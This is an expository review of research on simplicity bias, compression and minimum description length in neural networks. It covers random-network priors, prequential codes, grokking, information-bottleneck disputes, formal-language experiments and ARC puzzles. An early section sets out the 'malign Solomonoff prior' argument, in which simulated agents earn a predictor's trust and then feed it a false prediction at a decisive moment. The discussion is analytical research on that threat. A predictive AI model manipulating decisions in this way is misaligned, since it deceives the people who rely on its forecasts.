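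This is good evidence against a universal preference for smooth functions, but not against a preference for short descriptions. The output of addition modulo 27 has high total variation because it jumps, yet `(a+b)%27` is only eight characters long. A preference for short descriptions would favour the right function if the code used to write them includes remainders. The curves that Teney and colleagues' method learned for modular addition look like sine waves, which are also short to state. So is rounding a number down to a multiple of ten, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives as an example of a simple function that a preference for low-degree polynomials would miss.

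Teney and colleagues accept that the usual bias works very well on average. Their results still matter for an explicit penalty on description length, because any practical code also gives some functions shorter descriptions than others. A penalty that favours smooth functions should do little harm on photographs but real harm on some of the tabular datasets.

### Agents inside short programs

Paul Christiano's objection, which Mark Xu explains more fully in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, concerns the Solomonoff prior itself. Suppose someone uses the prior to predict what a person will type next, and an important decision depends on the prediction. One program that predicts the typing simulates our universe and picks out that person. The universe may have simple laws, but picking out one person in it takes many bits.

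A rival program simulates a different universe, with even simpler laws, until intelligent beings evolve. The program can be short, and the prior penalizes length but not running time. The beings might work out that predictors elsewhere give weight to programs like theirs. They could then make part of their universe reproduce the typing accurately. Their program would gain weight as its predictions came true, and they could send a false prediction when the decision arrived. Solomonoff's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits only the total error.

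Xu estimates that describing the whole universe takes 10 to 1,000 bytes, while the information that identifies the decision takes a megabyte or more. The first estimate is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, which takes 6 to 96 bytes to program, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for where to read the output. The beings can also concentrate on the cases that matter to them. If they target only one in a million to one in a billion universes, and one decision in a thousand, their predictions there gain a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$ in weight, or 30 to 40 bits.

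These numbers are guesses, and much of the argument depends on whether the manipulating program is shorter. One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then switches to manipulation must be longer than one that never switches. Xu answers that nobody has to write the switch into the program, because the beings decide on it themselves. Another objection is that the beings may be unable to control the parts of their universe that are simplest to read. Christiano answers that honest programs also need a complicated way of reading out their predictions, so the difficulty applies to both kinds of program. The comment *bits to specify camera on earth—bits saved from anthropic update* reduces the dispute to whether the strings that matter to important decisions have a simpler description than the strings that such beings sometimes output, but nobody has calculated the complexity of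 either.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so beings inside a program can't run it or simulate anyone else running it. This makes it unclear how they could search for worlds where people use it. One commenter on the post replies that understanding an algorithm well enough to exploit it often takes far less computation than running it. That may be true, but the beings would need to predict one particular decision in one particular world, and the argument gives no method for doing that.

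Opinion on the malign prior argument remains divided. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives it some credence because Solomonoff's predictor ignores that it would have to run on a computer inside the world. The post still expresses many reservations, and a comment under it points out that any real system would use an approximation, to which the argument may not apply. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* traces the worry to a more general one, that a reasoner may conclude it is probably inside someone's simulation. If that is right, a preference for short programs is not the underlying cause of the problem.

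The limit on running time seems to defeat this argument for neural networks, because a network that performs a fixed and practical number of steps can't simulate a universe until life evolves in it. A logarithmic penalty on running time, like Schmidhuber's, would be too weak to exclude simulated universes, since a run of $10^{100}$ steps adds only 332 bits. The argument still shows that a guarantee about total error doesn't guarantee trustworthy predictions.

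### Where extra pressure should hurt

If the critics are right, a stronger penalty on length should make some results worse even when the optimiser finds a low value of the penalised objective. A test of this has to confirm that training reached such a value, since a failed search could also produce a bad network.

The arguments differ on where the damage should appear. Bennett's implies that among networks that fit the training data perfectly, the shortest will often do worse on new cases than a longer one that rules out less. Teney and colleagues' results suggest that a penalty favouring smooth functions should hurt on some tabular and arithmetic tasks and make little difference in image classification. Grünwald and Langford's construction, by contrast, implies that when the model class is wrong, giving the model's length more weight than standard MDL does should reduce the error.

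## Whether networks compress without being rewarded for it

If ordinary training already favours short descriptions, trained networks should be measurably simple even though their objective doesn't reward simplicity. Measurements support this well for the functions that networks compute. For weights, the result depends on the code used to describe them. Compression of internal representations is common but isn't reliably associated with higher accuracy.

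### The functions that random networks compute

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues looked for a preference for simple functions in networks before training. They used functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function gives a one-bit answer for each of 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its answers as a 128-bit string and applied a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, much as it does in the Solomonoff prior.

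Earlier studies had found this pattern too, but they couldn't vary the strength of the preference, so some other property of networks might have been responsible for good generalisation. Mingard and colleagues varied it by changing the size of the random starting weights in networks with tanh activations, which squash every value into the range from −1 to 1. Larger starting weights weaken the preference in these networks. They compared starting weights with standard deviations of 1 and 8, training each network until it fitted 64 of the 128 answers and then testing it on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit any 64 answers, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing on the rest. The network with small starting weights made far fewer errors than the other on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones.

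With large starting weights, the preference for simple functions is weaker, but the researchers estimated that the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. The average function has a probability of $2^{-128}$, so each of the simplest functions has a probability of only about 3 in $10^{14}$. Complex functions are so numerous that they account for nearly all the remaining probability. With small starting weights, the preference almost exactly offsets the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases, so the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity.

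One of the experiments bears on whether an extra reward for simplicity would be redundant. The researchers set a limit on complexity and discarded every trained network whose function exceeded it. For the learner that picks at random among functions that fit the data, errors grew in proportion to the limit, so a tight limit helped a great deal. For the network with small starting weights, raising the limit above the complexity of the target made little difference, because the network seldom found a more complex function. A tight limit could not help the network with large starting weights, because in 10,000 attempts it never found a function with a complexity below about 70, and a lower limit would have discarded every result.

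Mingard and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent preserves random networks' bias toward simple functions. They multiplied the share of random networks at each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. The product closely matched the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found, for several targets and training set sizes. This partly answers Hänni's objection that gradient descent doesn't sample functions by volume, although a search has little opportunity to go wrong on a problem with only seven input bits.

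The evidence for larger problems is less direct because the networks were too large for the same researchers to repeat the full calculation. They trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Every network fitted its training images perfectly, but larger starting weights and more layers raised the error on new images. Randomly changing a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the simpler networks. These results follow the same pattern as before.

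Mingard and colleagues distinguish between why large networks generalise at all and how to improve a network that already generalises. Their results address the first question, while the dispute over rewarding compression explicitly is mostly about the second. A preference for simplicity strong enough to make networks generalise could still leave room for improvement. Mingard and colleagues couldn't make this preference much stronger than normal, so their experiments can't show whether a stronger one would help.

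### What the complexity measure misses

Sterkenburg also points out that this measure comes from one popular compression method among many possible codes. The networks' bias towards low complexity on this measure is interesting, but only a starting point for explaining which kinds of data that bias suits.

Mingard and colleagues had already noted that other complexity measures give similar results, and Sterkenburg quotes the remark. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) describes two such measures besides Lempel–Ziv. One reduces a function to a short logical expression, a sum of products, and counts its operations. The other measures how often nearby inputs get different outputs.

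Because such different measures agree, the pattern is unlikely to be an artifact of Lempel–Ziv compression. But each measure misses regularities that a program could use. The parity of all seven bits has a very short program, but it needs 64 terms when written as a sum of products, so it counts as highly complex by the first measure. The experiments therefore support a preference for functions that are simple in several practical senses, but not for every function with a short program, which the comparison with Solomonoff would require.

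### Number sequences and language models

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether language models assign more probability to simpler number sequences. They defined a small language of expressions that combine the number 2 and the position $i$ in the sequence using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ generates 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for an expression that generates it. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

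GPT-3 had trained on a large amount of human writing, in which simple sequences are presumably more common than complicated ones, so it may have learned its preference for simple sequences from its data. To test whether the preference exists before training, the researchers also tested GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights. Each random network generated a sequence of ten symbols of two kinds, and the sequence's complexity was the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The sequence 0000000000 has a complexity of 1 and 0101010101 has a complexity of 2. The untrained networks produced low-complexity sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and trained GPT-2 models had an even stronger preference. In a further test with 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each source, both the trained and the untrained networks produced simpler sequences, on average,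 than a fair coin would.

Repetition is a modest kind of simplicity, though. A network with random weights that tends to repeat its last output would pass the test without representing any rule. The GPT-3 result covers a richer set of rules, but the training data may explain it. Neither experiment shows that the architecture alone favours short arithmetic rules.

### Labels and weights

The code lengths that Blier and Ollivier reported in 2018 were the first strong evidence that large networks trained in the usual way compress their data, even when the code has to account for the model. The comparison below is for the labels and assumes that the receiver already has the images.

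| Code | MNIST, bits | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10, bits | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| Compressed network weights | over 400,000 | 98.4% | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

(For the variational code, the running text of the paper gives slightly worse figures, with accuracies of 95.5% and 61.6%.)

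The prequential code took less than one bit per CIFAR-10 label, compared with 3.3 bits in a plain list. The variational code was about twice as long as the prequential code on CIFAR-10 and over five times as long on MNIST, even though variational training explicitly minimises a code length. The networks with the shortest variational codes were small and far less accurate on CIFAR-10 than ordinary networks.

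This comparison shows that minimising one code length can give a longer description than ordinary training achieves under another code. Blier and Ollivier suggest three possible reasons. Training may not have found the best distribution over the weights, the family of independent Gaussians may have been too narrow to contain a good one, or the exact Bayesian code may be longer than the prequential code. They doubt that the prior was the cause, since several other priors gave similar results. The first two reasons concern how well the objective was approximated, and newer variational methods have changed how well this can be done. The experiment is therefore evidence against one way of including the weights' code length in the objective, and much weaker evidence against including it in general.

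"Ordinary training" also included some pressure towards simplicity. The networks behind the best prequential codes used dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or early stopping, and the best CIFAR-10 result also used altered copies of the training images. Adding those copies and batch normalisation, which rescales the activations, shortened the code for the same architecture. These techniques don't penalise description length, but they do limit overfitting.

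A more basic difficulty is that a network has a short prequential code whenever it predicts well from each amount of data along the way, which is close to saying that it generalises at every sample size. A short code therefore doesn't show that a separate property, simplicity, explains the generalisation. Codes that describe the trained weights directly would be more independent evidence, but the ones in the table were longer than the list of labels.

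Goldblum and colleagues did obtain short codes for weights. They turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images by making each column a pixel, then trained convolutional networks on the images. These networks assume that neighbouring pixels are related, which is no help with such tables, but they still predicted well. An Occam bound based on their compressed size came close to explaining the test error. The compression method, from *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022), confines the weights to a small subspace of all possible settings and rounds them. The result therefore shows that good networks with short codes exist and that training can find them within the subspace, but not that unrestricted training would find one.

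Ordinary training clearly doesn't compress when the labels are random. Standard networks can memorise random labels perfectly, although no code can shorten them by more than a few bits. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on random MNIST labels with the variational objective, its weights held no information about the labels and it gave every label equal probability. On the true labels, about half of the total code length was information in the weights. An explicit penalty on information in the weights therefore changes what a network learns from noise. This result doesn't show how much the penalty changes learning on real datasets, where only some of the labels are noisy.

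### Regret and the generalisation gap

Yang and colleagues tested whether the prequential regret, a proxy for the length of the model, predicts how well a network generalises. They trained 540 residual networks, a standard type for images, on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. The runs differed in depth, batch size, weight decay, random seed and training subset. To compute the regret, they split each training set into up to 40 blocks of increasing size, and the network predicted the labels in each block before training on them.

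Among networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, which is the test loss minus the training loss. An earlier estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set had a correlation of 0.25 with the gap. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the regret's correlation with the gap was again above 0.9 across 99 networks that differed in depth, weight decay and dropout.

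The contrast between 0.92 and 0.25 overstates what regret adds. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the difficulty of estimating the older measure, which requires fitting a probability distribution over an enormous number of weights. Combining that measure with one for the representations gave 0.84. The older figures also come from another team's published results, which used the same settings.

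Part of the high correlation follows from the definitions. Divided by the number of images, the two quantities are

$$\text{regret} = \text{average loss on each next block} - \text{final training loss},$$

$$\text{gap} = \text{test loss} - \text{final training loss}.$$

Both subtract the same number. The remaining terms are also alike, because the next block consists of images the network hasn't trained on yet, drawn from the same source. The blocks grow, so the network predicts roughly half of all the images after it has already trained on about half of the data or more. The regret needs no separate test set, but it is computed largely by testing the network on data before training on them, so it should predict the test loss.

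Even a perfect correlation across runs wouldn't show that penalising regret improves a network. Weight decay and depth varied between runs, and they may affect both the regret and the gap even if the regret and the gap don't affect each other. Causation may also run the other way, since predicting new images well gives a network low regret.

A penalty on regret could even reward a useless network, such as one that gives each of ten classes a probability of one tenth whatever the input. Each label takes 3.32 bits both before and after training, so the regret is zero. The gap between training and test loss is also zero, and the accuracy is 10%. Something similar happened in three of the CIFAR-100 runs, where strong weight decay left small networks with training accuracies below 25% and negative regret. Penalising the whole prequential code length would avoid the problem, because uniform guessing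 makes the code long. But it would mean training the network to predict data it hasn't seen yet, which takes many training runs for every evaluation.

The paper also derives a bound on test error from the regret, but the bound doesn't explain the correlation. Its proof adds the bits needed to state which examples were in the training set and which were in the test set. Suppose a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong. A random split separates the examples that way with probability exactly one over the number of possible splits, and the extra bits multiply the allowed failure probability by the same factor. The bound therefore never rules out a network that is wrong on the entire test set, however small its regret.

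### Grokking

Small networks that learn arithmetic make it easier to see when and why a network becomes simple, which measurements at the end of training can't show. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on half of the entries in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. The networks got almost all of those entries right within a thousand steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on the other half. The researchers called this late generalisation grokking.

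A network learning addition modulo 97 may first memorise answers and later switch to the rule. If it does, its description length should rise and then fall steeply, because the rule is much shorter than a list of answers. There are 9,409 pairs of numbers to add, and listing the answers for half of them takes about 31,000 bits. The rule `(a+b)%97` takes 64 bits in a language that has these operations.

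DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, found that a network's complexity rose while it was memorising and fell as it began to generalise. To measure complexity, they simplified the network's weights as far as they could without changing its loss by much, then compressed the result and measured its size. Their result is better evidence than a correlation across different networks, because they followed the same network through both stages.

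Prediction loss does little to explain the fall. By the time it starts, the network already fits the training answers almost perfectly, so the rule can save only a few more bits on the data. Nearly all of the saving is in the description of the model, which the usual loss doesn't count. Something else must favour the rule, and the obvious candidate is weight decay, which grokking experiments commonly include. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the number of training examples needed. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a network that had learned addition modulo 113. The general method had formed gradually while the memorised answers were still in place. Test accuracy jumped when those answers were removed from the weights, a process that weight decay encourages.

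If weight decay is responsible for grokking, then grokking is an example of compression with a mild reward, since penalising large weights is a rough way of rewarding compression. But grokking can also happen without weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced the usual failure of unregularised networks to grok to rounding errors. Once a network fits its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its outputs, until the computer can no longer represent the differences between them and learning stops. When the researchers prevented these errors, networks grokked without any regularisation.

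Weight decay speeds up grokking but isn't necessary for it. The description length might still fall less without weight decay, because a network can learn to generalise and still keep its memorised answers. Measuring complexity as DeMoss and colleagues did, in networks trained as Prieto and colleagues trained theirs, would show whether it does.

### The dispute over compressed representations

A network might also compress its inputs by discarding details that don't matter for the answer. The usual measure is the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations, which is the number of bits of information the activations contain about the input. Information bottleneck theory holds that a good representation keeps the bits that help predict the label and as few others as possible.

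Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that networks compress their inputs during ordinary training, without an explicit reward for doing so. In their experiments, the layers first gained information about the labels and then, during a much longer second phase, lost information about the inputs. They attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small sample of the data, and proposed that the compression is why networks generalise.

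Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, disputed each part of the claim. The compression phase appeared with tanh activations but generally not with ReLU, the more common choice. It also appeared when every training step used the full dataset, so random sampling was not the cause. Some networks generalised well without compressing, and others compressed but did not generalise well.

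The activation functions give different results because of how researchers estimated mutual information. They sorted the activations into bins and counted how many inputs fell into each. As the weights grow, tanh pushes most values close to −1 or 1, so they collect in the outermost bins and the estimate falls. ReLU has no upper limit, so its values can keep spreading out.

A deeper problem is that the binned estimates measure how tightly the activations cluster, not mutual information. The true mutual information is infinite, because an exact real number can have unlimited digits, so the activations of an ordinary network can identify a continuous input exactly.

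*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) avoided this by using networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten units has 1,024 possible patterns, so it can hold at most ten bits, and 10,000 test images are enough to estimate how many it does hold. With wider layers, almost every image gets its own pattern, and the estimate reflects only the number of images. An earlier study of binary networks used layers of 20 units, which have about a million possible patterns, but at most 60,000 images.

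They trained 375 networks on four datasets and found some compression in every group of experiments. In a large majority, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. In one network trained on digits, it fell to just above 3.3 bits, barely more than is needed to tell ten classes apart. Something like the disputed phase therefore occurs in these networks. But in the runs they show in detail, the information peaked at the very start, when random weights assign arbitrary patterns to the images, so part of the fall is the loss of this initial noise.

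Whether compression helped is a different question. For each architecture, Nothnagel and Geiger varied the weight decay and correlated the final information about the input with accuracy. A negative number means that networks with more compressed representations were more accurate. These are the results for the last hidden layer on two datasets, with FashionMNIST consisting of pictures of clothes:

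| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Wide first layer, then three layers of 20 units | −0.76 | −0.36 |
| LeNet5, a small convolutional network | −0.57 | −0.29 |
| Small network, 50 units in the first layer | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Narrowing to a bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Narrowing, then widening again | 0.78 | 0.60 |

All the correlations except −0.29 are statistically significant. Their sign depends on the architecture and is the same for both datasets. Across all the layers and datasets in the study, 12 of the 19 correlations were significantly positive and four were significantly negative. A positive correlation means that compression was associated with lower accuracy.

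Weight decay explains some of the variation. In the small network on FashionMNIST, increasing it raised both the accuracy and the information about the input up to a certain strength, then lowered both. In the wide network on MNIST, increasing it lowered the accuracy but raised the information, which the researchers did not expect and leave for future work. They point out that a layer can lose bits by discarding either irrelevant details or information it needs for the task. The measure counts both as compression, so the choice of weight decay settings can determine the sign of the correlation.

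Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, kept the mutual information finite by adding noise to the activations of about 500 networks. These covered eight architectures, including transformers, and five datasets of images and text. They compared mutual information with how tightly the activations of each class cluster together. The two can differ. In an artificial example, heavy noise lowered the mutual information even when each class's activations were spread out, while tight clusters lowered it with little noise. In the trained networks the relationship was nonlinear, and some training settings reversed its direction. They conjecture that how well a network generalises affects both quantities, in which case low mutual information would be a side effect of good generalisation and not its cause.

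Some networks are built to be reversible, so that the input can be reconstructed from the representation. They can develop very little of the clustering seen in ordinary classifiers, but they still generalise as well as the best conventional ones. A network therefore does not need to discard information about the input to generalise well.

The regret study need not contradict this, because compressed representations can go with less overfitting in one comparison and more errors in another. In the results that Yang and colleagues list for comparison, more information in the representations went with a larger generalisation gap, with a correlation of up to 0.72, so compression looked beneficial. But a network that underfits has a small gap and low accuracy, and that comparison left out networks with a training accuracy of 85% or less. Nothnagel and Geiger measured accuracy itself and included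 settings with so much weight decay that the networks underfitted.

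## Whether an explicit charge improves generalisation

An experiment can show that charging a network for its description length improves generalisation only if it changes the charge and keeps everything else the same. Experiments on small formal languages come close to this, and in them the charge improves generalisation. A better-known success on visual puzzles is harder to interpret, because its loss leaves out the description length of the weights and its architecture was designed by hand for the puzzles.

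### A correct network that the usual objectives reject

Lan and colleagues built an LSTM by hand for $a^nb^n$. Its memory holds the number of a's so far minus the number of b's, and it gives the right probabilities at every step for strings of any length. They then trained 3,360 LSTMs of the same size in the ordinary way, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the L1 or L2 penalty, dropout and early stopping. They picked the one with the lowest loss on held-out strings longer than any in training.

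The winning network was trained with early stopping but without dropout or either penalty. It handled every string with up to 72 a's, but at 73 it began to accept strings with one b missing. The longest training string had 21 a's and the longest held-out string had 71, so the network failed almost as soon as the strings became longer than those used to select it.

On the training data, the hand-built and the trained network have the same prediction loss to three digits, 0.358 per symbol. Adding an L1 or L2 penalty makes the hand-built network look far worse, for a reason specific to LSTMs. At every step, the LSTM multiplies its count by a "forget gate", a number between 0 and 1. A gate of 0.999 would leave only 37% of an early count after 1,000 steps. Exact counting therefore needs a gate that is practically equal to 1, which takes large weights, and the hand-built network uses 127. With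 the weakest L1 penalty that Lan and colleagues tried, its total is 250, against 16.7 for the trained network. (That penalty is still very harsh next to a loss of 0.358.)

Under MDL the order reverses, with a total of 3,920 for the hand-built network and 5,880 for the trained one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any network straight from gradient descent would have a long description on this measure, however well it generalised. Lan and colleagues converted each of the trained network's weights to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000. Most such fractions have long codes, and gradient descent did not favour the short ones.

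Lan and colleagues also mapped each objective around the hand-built network along two random directions. The network scored lowest on the map under MDL but not under L1 or L2. But even a small step along these directions turns round weights into long fractions, which MDL penalises, so a wrong network with round weights could easily score lowest on its own map too. They also didn't train any network with MDL in this study, so it shows how particular networks score on each objective but doesn't show what minimising the objectives would produce.

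### Six languages, each with a golden network

Abudy and colleagues did minimise the objectives, starting from a golden network for each of six languages. A golden network had to match the true probability of every possible next symbol, which is stricter than ranking the right symbol first. The languages were:

- $a^nb^n$, which needs one counter, and $a^nb^nc^n$, which needs two.
- Dyck-1, strings of correctly matched parentheses such as (())(), which needs one counter.
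- Dyck-2, which mixes parentheses and square brackets, as in [()]([]). The network has to remember which kind of bracket it opened last, so it needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first.
- Arithmetic syntax, nested sums of 1s such as ((1+1)+1), which also needs a stack.
- Toy English, which has one noun and three verbs and allows sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep", as well as relative clauses.

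Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead of gradient descent because the MDL score changes in jumps. The algorithm starts with one copy of the golden network among random ones. It then repeatedly compares two networks and replaces the worse-scoring one with a mutated copy of the other. Mutations can change weights and activation functions, and can add or remove units and connections. They ran this search with four objectives for each language: MDL, prediction loss plus an L1 penalty, prediction loss plus an L2 penalty, and prediction loss alone. For prediction loss alone, they capped network length at three times the golden network's to stop networks from growing without limit.

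They scored each resulting network by how far its loss on test strings exceeded the lowest possible loss, as a percentage of the latter:

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Arithmetic syntax | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
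| Toy English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

(A slightly negative gap is possible because the test strings are only a finite part of the language.)

For each language, the four searches used the same data and the same starting network, so the objective probably caused these gaps. The other objectives failed by overfitting. On toy English, the search without a penalty found a network about three times as long as the golden one. This network encoded the training sentences in 90 fewer bits than the golden one, but predicted new sentences much worse.

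The percentages understate the error of giving zero probability to a symbol that then occurs. This error would make the loss infinite, but Abudy and colleagues replaced such zeros with $10^{-10}$, so each one adds 33 bits. Of the 18 networks found without MDL, 16 made this error, including the L1 network for $a^nb^n$, whose gap is only 0.2%. That network rules out some strings in the language, but they are so rare, perhaps one in several thousand, that they barely affect the average.

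MDL's network for toy English also ruled out some grammatical sentences. MDL failed on toy English and Dyck-2 by Abudy and colleagues' own standard, because it replaced the golden network with a worse one. On Dyck-2, the search shortened the network from 579 bits to 327, while the training data took only 9 more bits to encode. The total fell by 243 bits, but the gap on test strings rose from zero to 2.0%. At that rate, the golden network would have the lower total only with about 29 times as much training data. The coin example showed the same delay in adopting a true rule.

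### When only the weights can change

L1 and L2 penalties usually apply to networks with a fixed architecture, so letting the search add units may have put them at a disadvantage. Abudy and colleagues therefore repeated the searches with mutations restricted to weights and biases, starting only from copies of the golden network:

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
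| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Dyck-2 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Arithmetic syntax | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
| Toy English | 0.8% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 38.4% |

MDL's advantage nearly disappeared on the first two languages and shrank to about one percentage point on Dyck-1. None of the networks for these three languages gave zero probability to a symbol that occurred. Most of the damage in the first experiment therefore came from units and connections that the search added to memorise the sample. On Dyck-2, MDL's lead over L1 fell from 14 points to 3.

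On toy English, the lead over L1 rises slightly, from 11 points to 12, and the lead over L2 doubles. One possible reason is that the golden network for toy English is large enough to memorise sentences without any new units. It takes 870 bits, compared with 139 for $a^nb^n$. But each figure comes from a single run, so some of the differences between the two tables may be due to chance.

MDL penalises units, connections and the digits of the weights together, and the two experiments only partly separate their effects. Results on the first three languages suggest that a simple penalty on the number of units and connections might have done nearly as well as the full code, but neither experiment tried one. The results for toy English suggest that the digits matter as well, although with a fixed architecture MDL can still save bits by making weights simpler or setting them to zero.

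### How far the language experiments go

The golden network already provides most of the solution, so the search only has to avoid making it worse. For some languages the test was even easier for MDL, because the golden networks had already done well on that objective. The one for Dyck-1 came from an earlier search that minimised MDL, and those for $a^nb^n$ and $a^nb^nc^n$ came from the 2021 paper by Lan, Geyer and colleagues, which also trained networks with MDL. The search could also use the golden networks' special activation functions, such as a remainder after division by 3 for Dyck-2.

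The 2021 paper is better evidence that MDL can find a correct rule, because its searches didn't start from a correct network. They produced networks that are correct for strings of any length in several languages, including $a^nb^n$ and Dyck-1, but failed on Dyck-2 because of search limits. A later benchmark by Lan, Chemla and Katzir found that these networks generalised much better from small samples than recurrent networks trained on standard losses. But the networks in that comparison differed in architecture and search method as well as objective. The golden-network experiments hold the architecture and search method fixed, but start the search from a correct network.

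The comparison with L1 and L2 also depends on the strength of the penalties, and Abudy and colleagues report only one strength for each. Their results imply that the L1 penalty was light. On Dyck-1, the L1 search moved from a network whose absolute weights sum to 7.0 to one where they sum to 25.6, because this saved 56 bits on the training data. That lowers the objective only if each unit of weight adds no more than about 3 bits. A stronger penalty would have ranked the golden network above this one, but it would also have shrunk the correct weights more. In practice, L1 users would tune the strength on held-out data, a step MDL doesn't require.

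Most of the tests are weak measures of out-of-distribution generalisation. The Dyck test strings have at most 10 symbols, while training strings could have up to 200. The tests for $a^nb^n$ and $a^nb^nc^n$ do include strings with up to 1,000 more a's than any in training, but the score weights each string by its probability, so these long strings barely affect it. A low score therefore shows that a network has the right probabilities for common strings, but confirming that it has the right rule requires inspecting the network or testing it separately on long strings.

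A third experiment used gradient descent, again starting from golden networks. It covered only the three languages whose golden networks have smooth activation functions, and it left out MDL because gradient descent can't minimise it. Without a penalty, the networks hardly changed. The gap rose from 0.1% to 0.2% on $a^nb^n$, from 0.0% to 0.1% on $a^nb^nc^n$ and from 0.8% to 1.0% on Dyck-1. The penalties did more harm, with gaps of up to 5.0% for L1 and 4.4% for L2. In five of the six runs with a penalty, the training loss rose as well, so the harm came mainly from shrinking the weights of a correct network rather than from memorising the data.

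Abudy and colleagues conclude that gradient descent can't repair a flawed objective. Their result does show that the golden networks aren't exact minima of the usual losses, but ordinary training moved away from them very slowly. The results from the 3,360 LSTMs suggest that ordinary training has more trouble reaching a correct network than staying at one, and the gradient descent experiment doesn't address that problem.

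The largest of the golden networks takes 967 bits, about as many as thirty 32-bit weights. Abudy and colleagues expected transformers to benefit from the charge too, but had not tested this.

### A network trained on one puzzle

Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark shows a few pairs of small coloured input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, then one more input whose output is missing. A solver gets two guesses at the missing grid, and a guess counts only if every cell is right.

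Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, applied MDL to these puzzles with a method called CompressARC. They reasoned that the shortest program that prints a whole puzzle, with the missing grid filled in somehow, will probably fill it in according to the rule. Nobody can search all programs, so they restricted the search to programs that run one particular neural network. For each puzzle, the method works as follows:

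1. It creates a new network with 76,000 random weights $\theta$. The network has seen no other puzzle.
2. It draws a set of numbers $z$ from a Gaussian distribution with adjustable means $\mu$ and variances $\Sigma$. This is the network's only input, called the latent input.
3. The network turns $z$ into a probability for each colour in every cell of every grid, including the missing one.
4. Gradient descent adjusts $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and $\theta$ to lower the loss
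$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big) + \text{cross-entropy on the known grids}.$$
5. After 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card, the method guesses the grids that the network produced most often for the missing output. Confident answers count for more, and those from the first 150 steps count for almost nothing.

The loss has the same form as the variational code described earlier, with $z$ in place of the weights. The first term is the number of bits needed to send $z$, and the second is the number needed to correct the network's errors.

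One puzzle shows what the charge on $z$ does. The grid is divided into boxes, and the right colour for a box depends on whether it lies above, below, left or right of the centre. The latent input has 18 parts, and the information in 14 of them fell to zero during training. The remaining four held, among other things, the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

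In some repetitions of this experiment, the charge also reduced one of the four necessary parts to zero, and the network then usually failed to find the answer. Liao and Gu tried to prevent this by setting a minimum amount of information for each part, but they never saw a lost part recover.

CompressARC, a network that learns only from two or three examples, solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 training puzzles, which are easier.

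### Bits that the loss doesn't count

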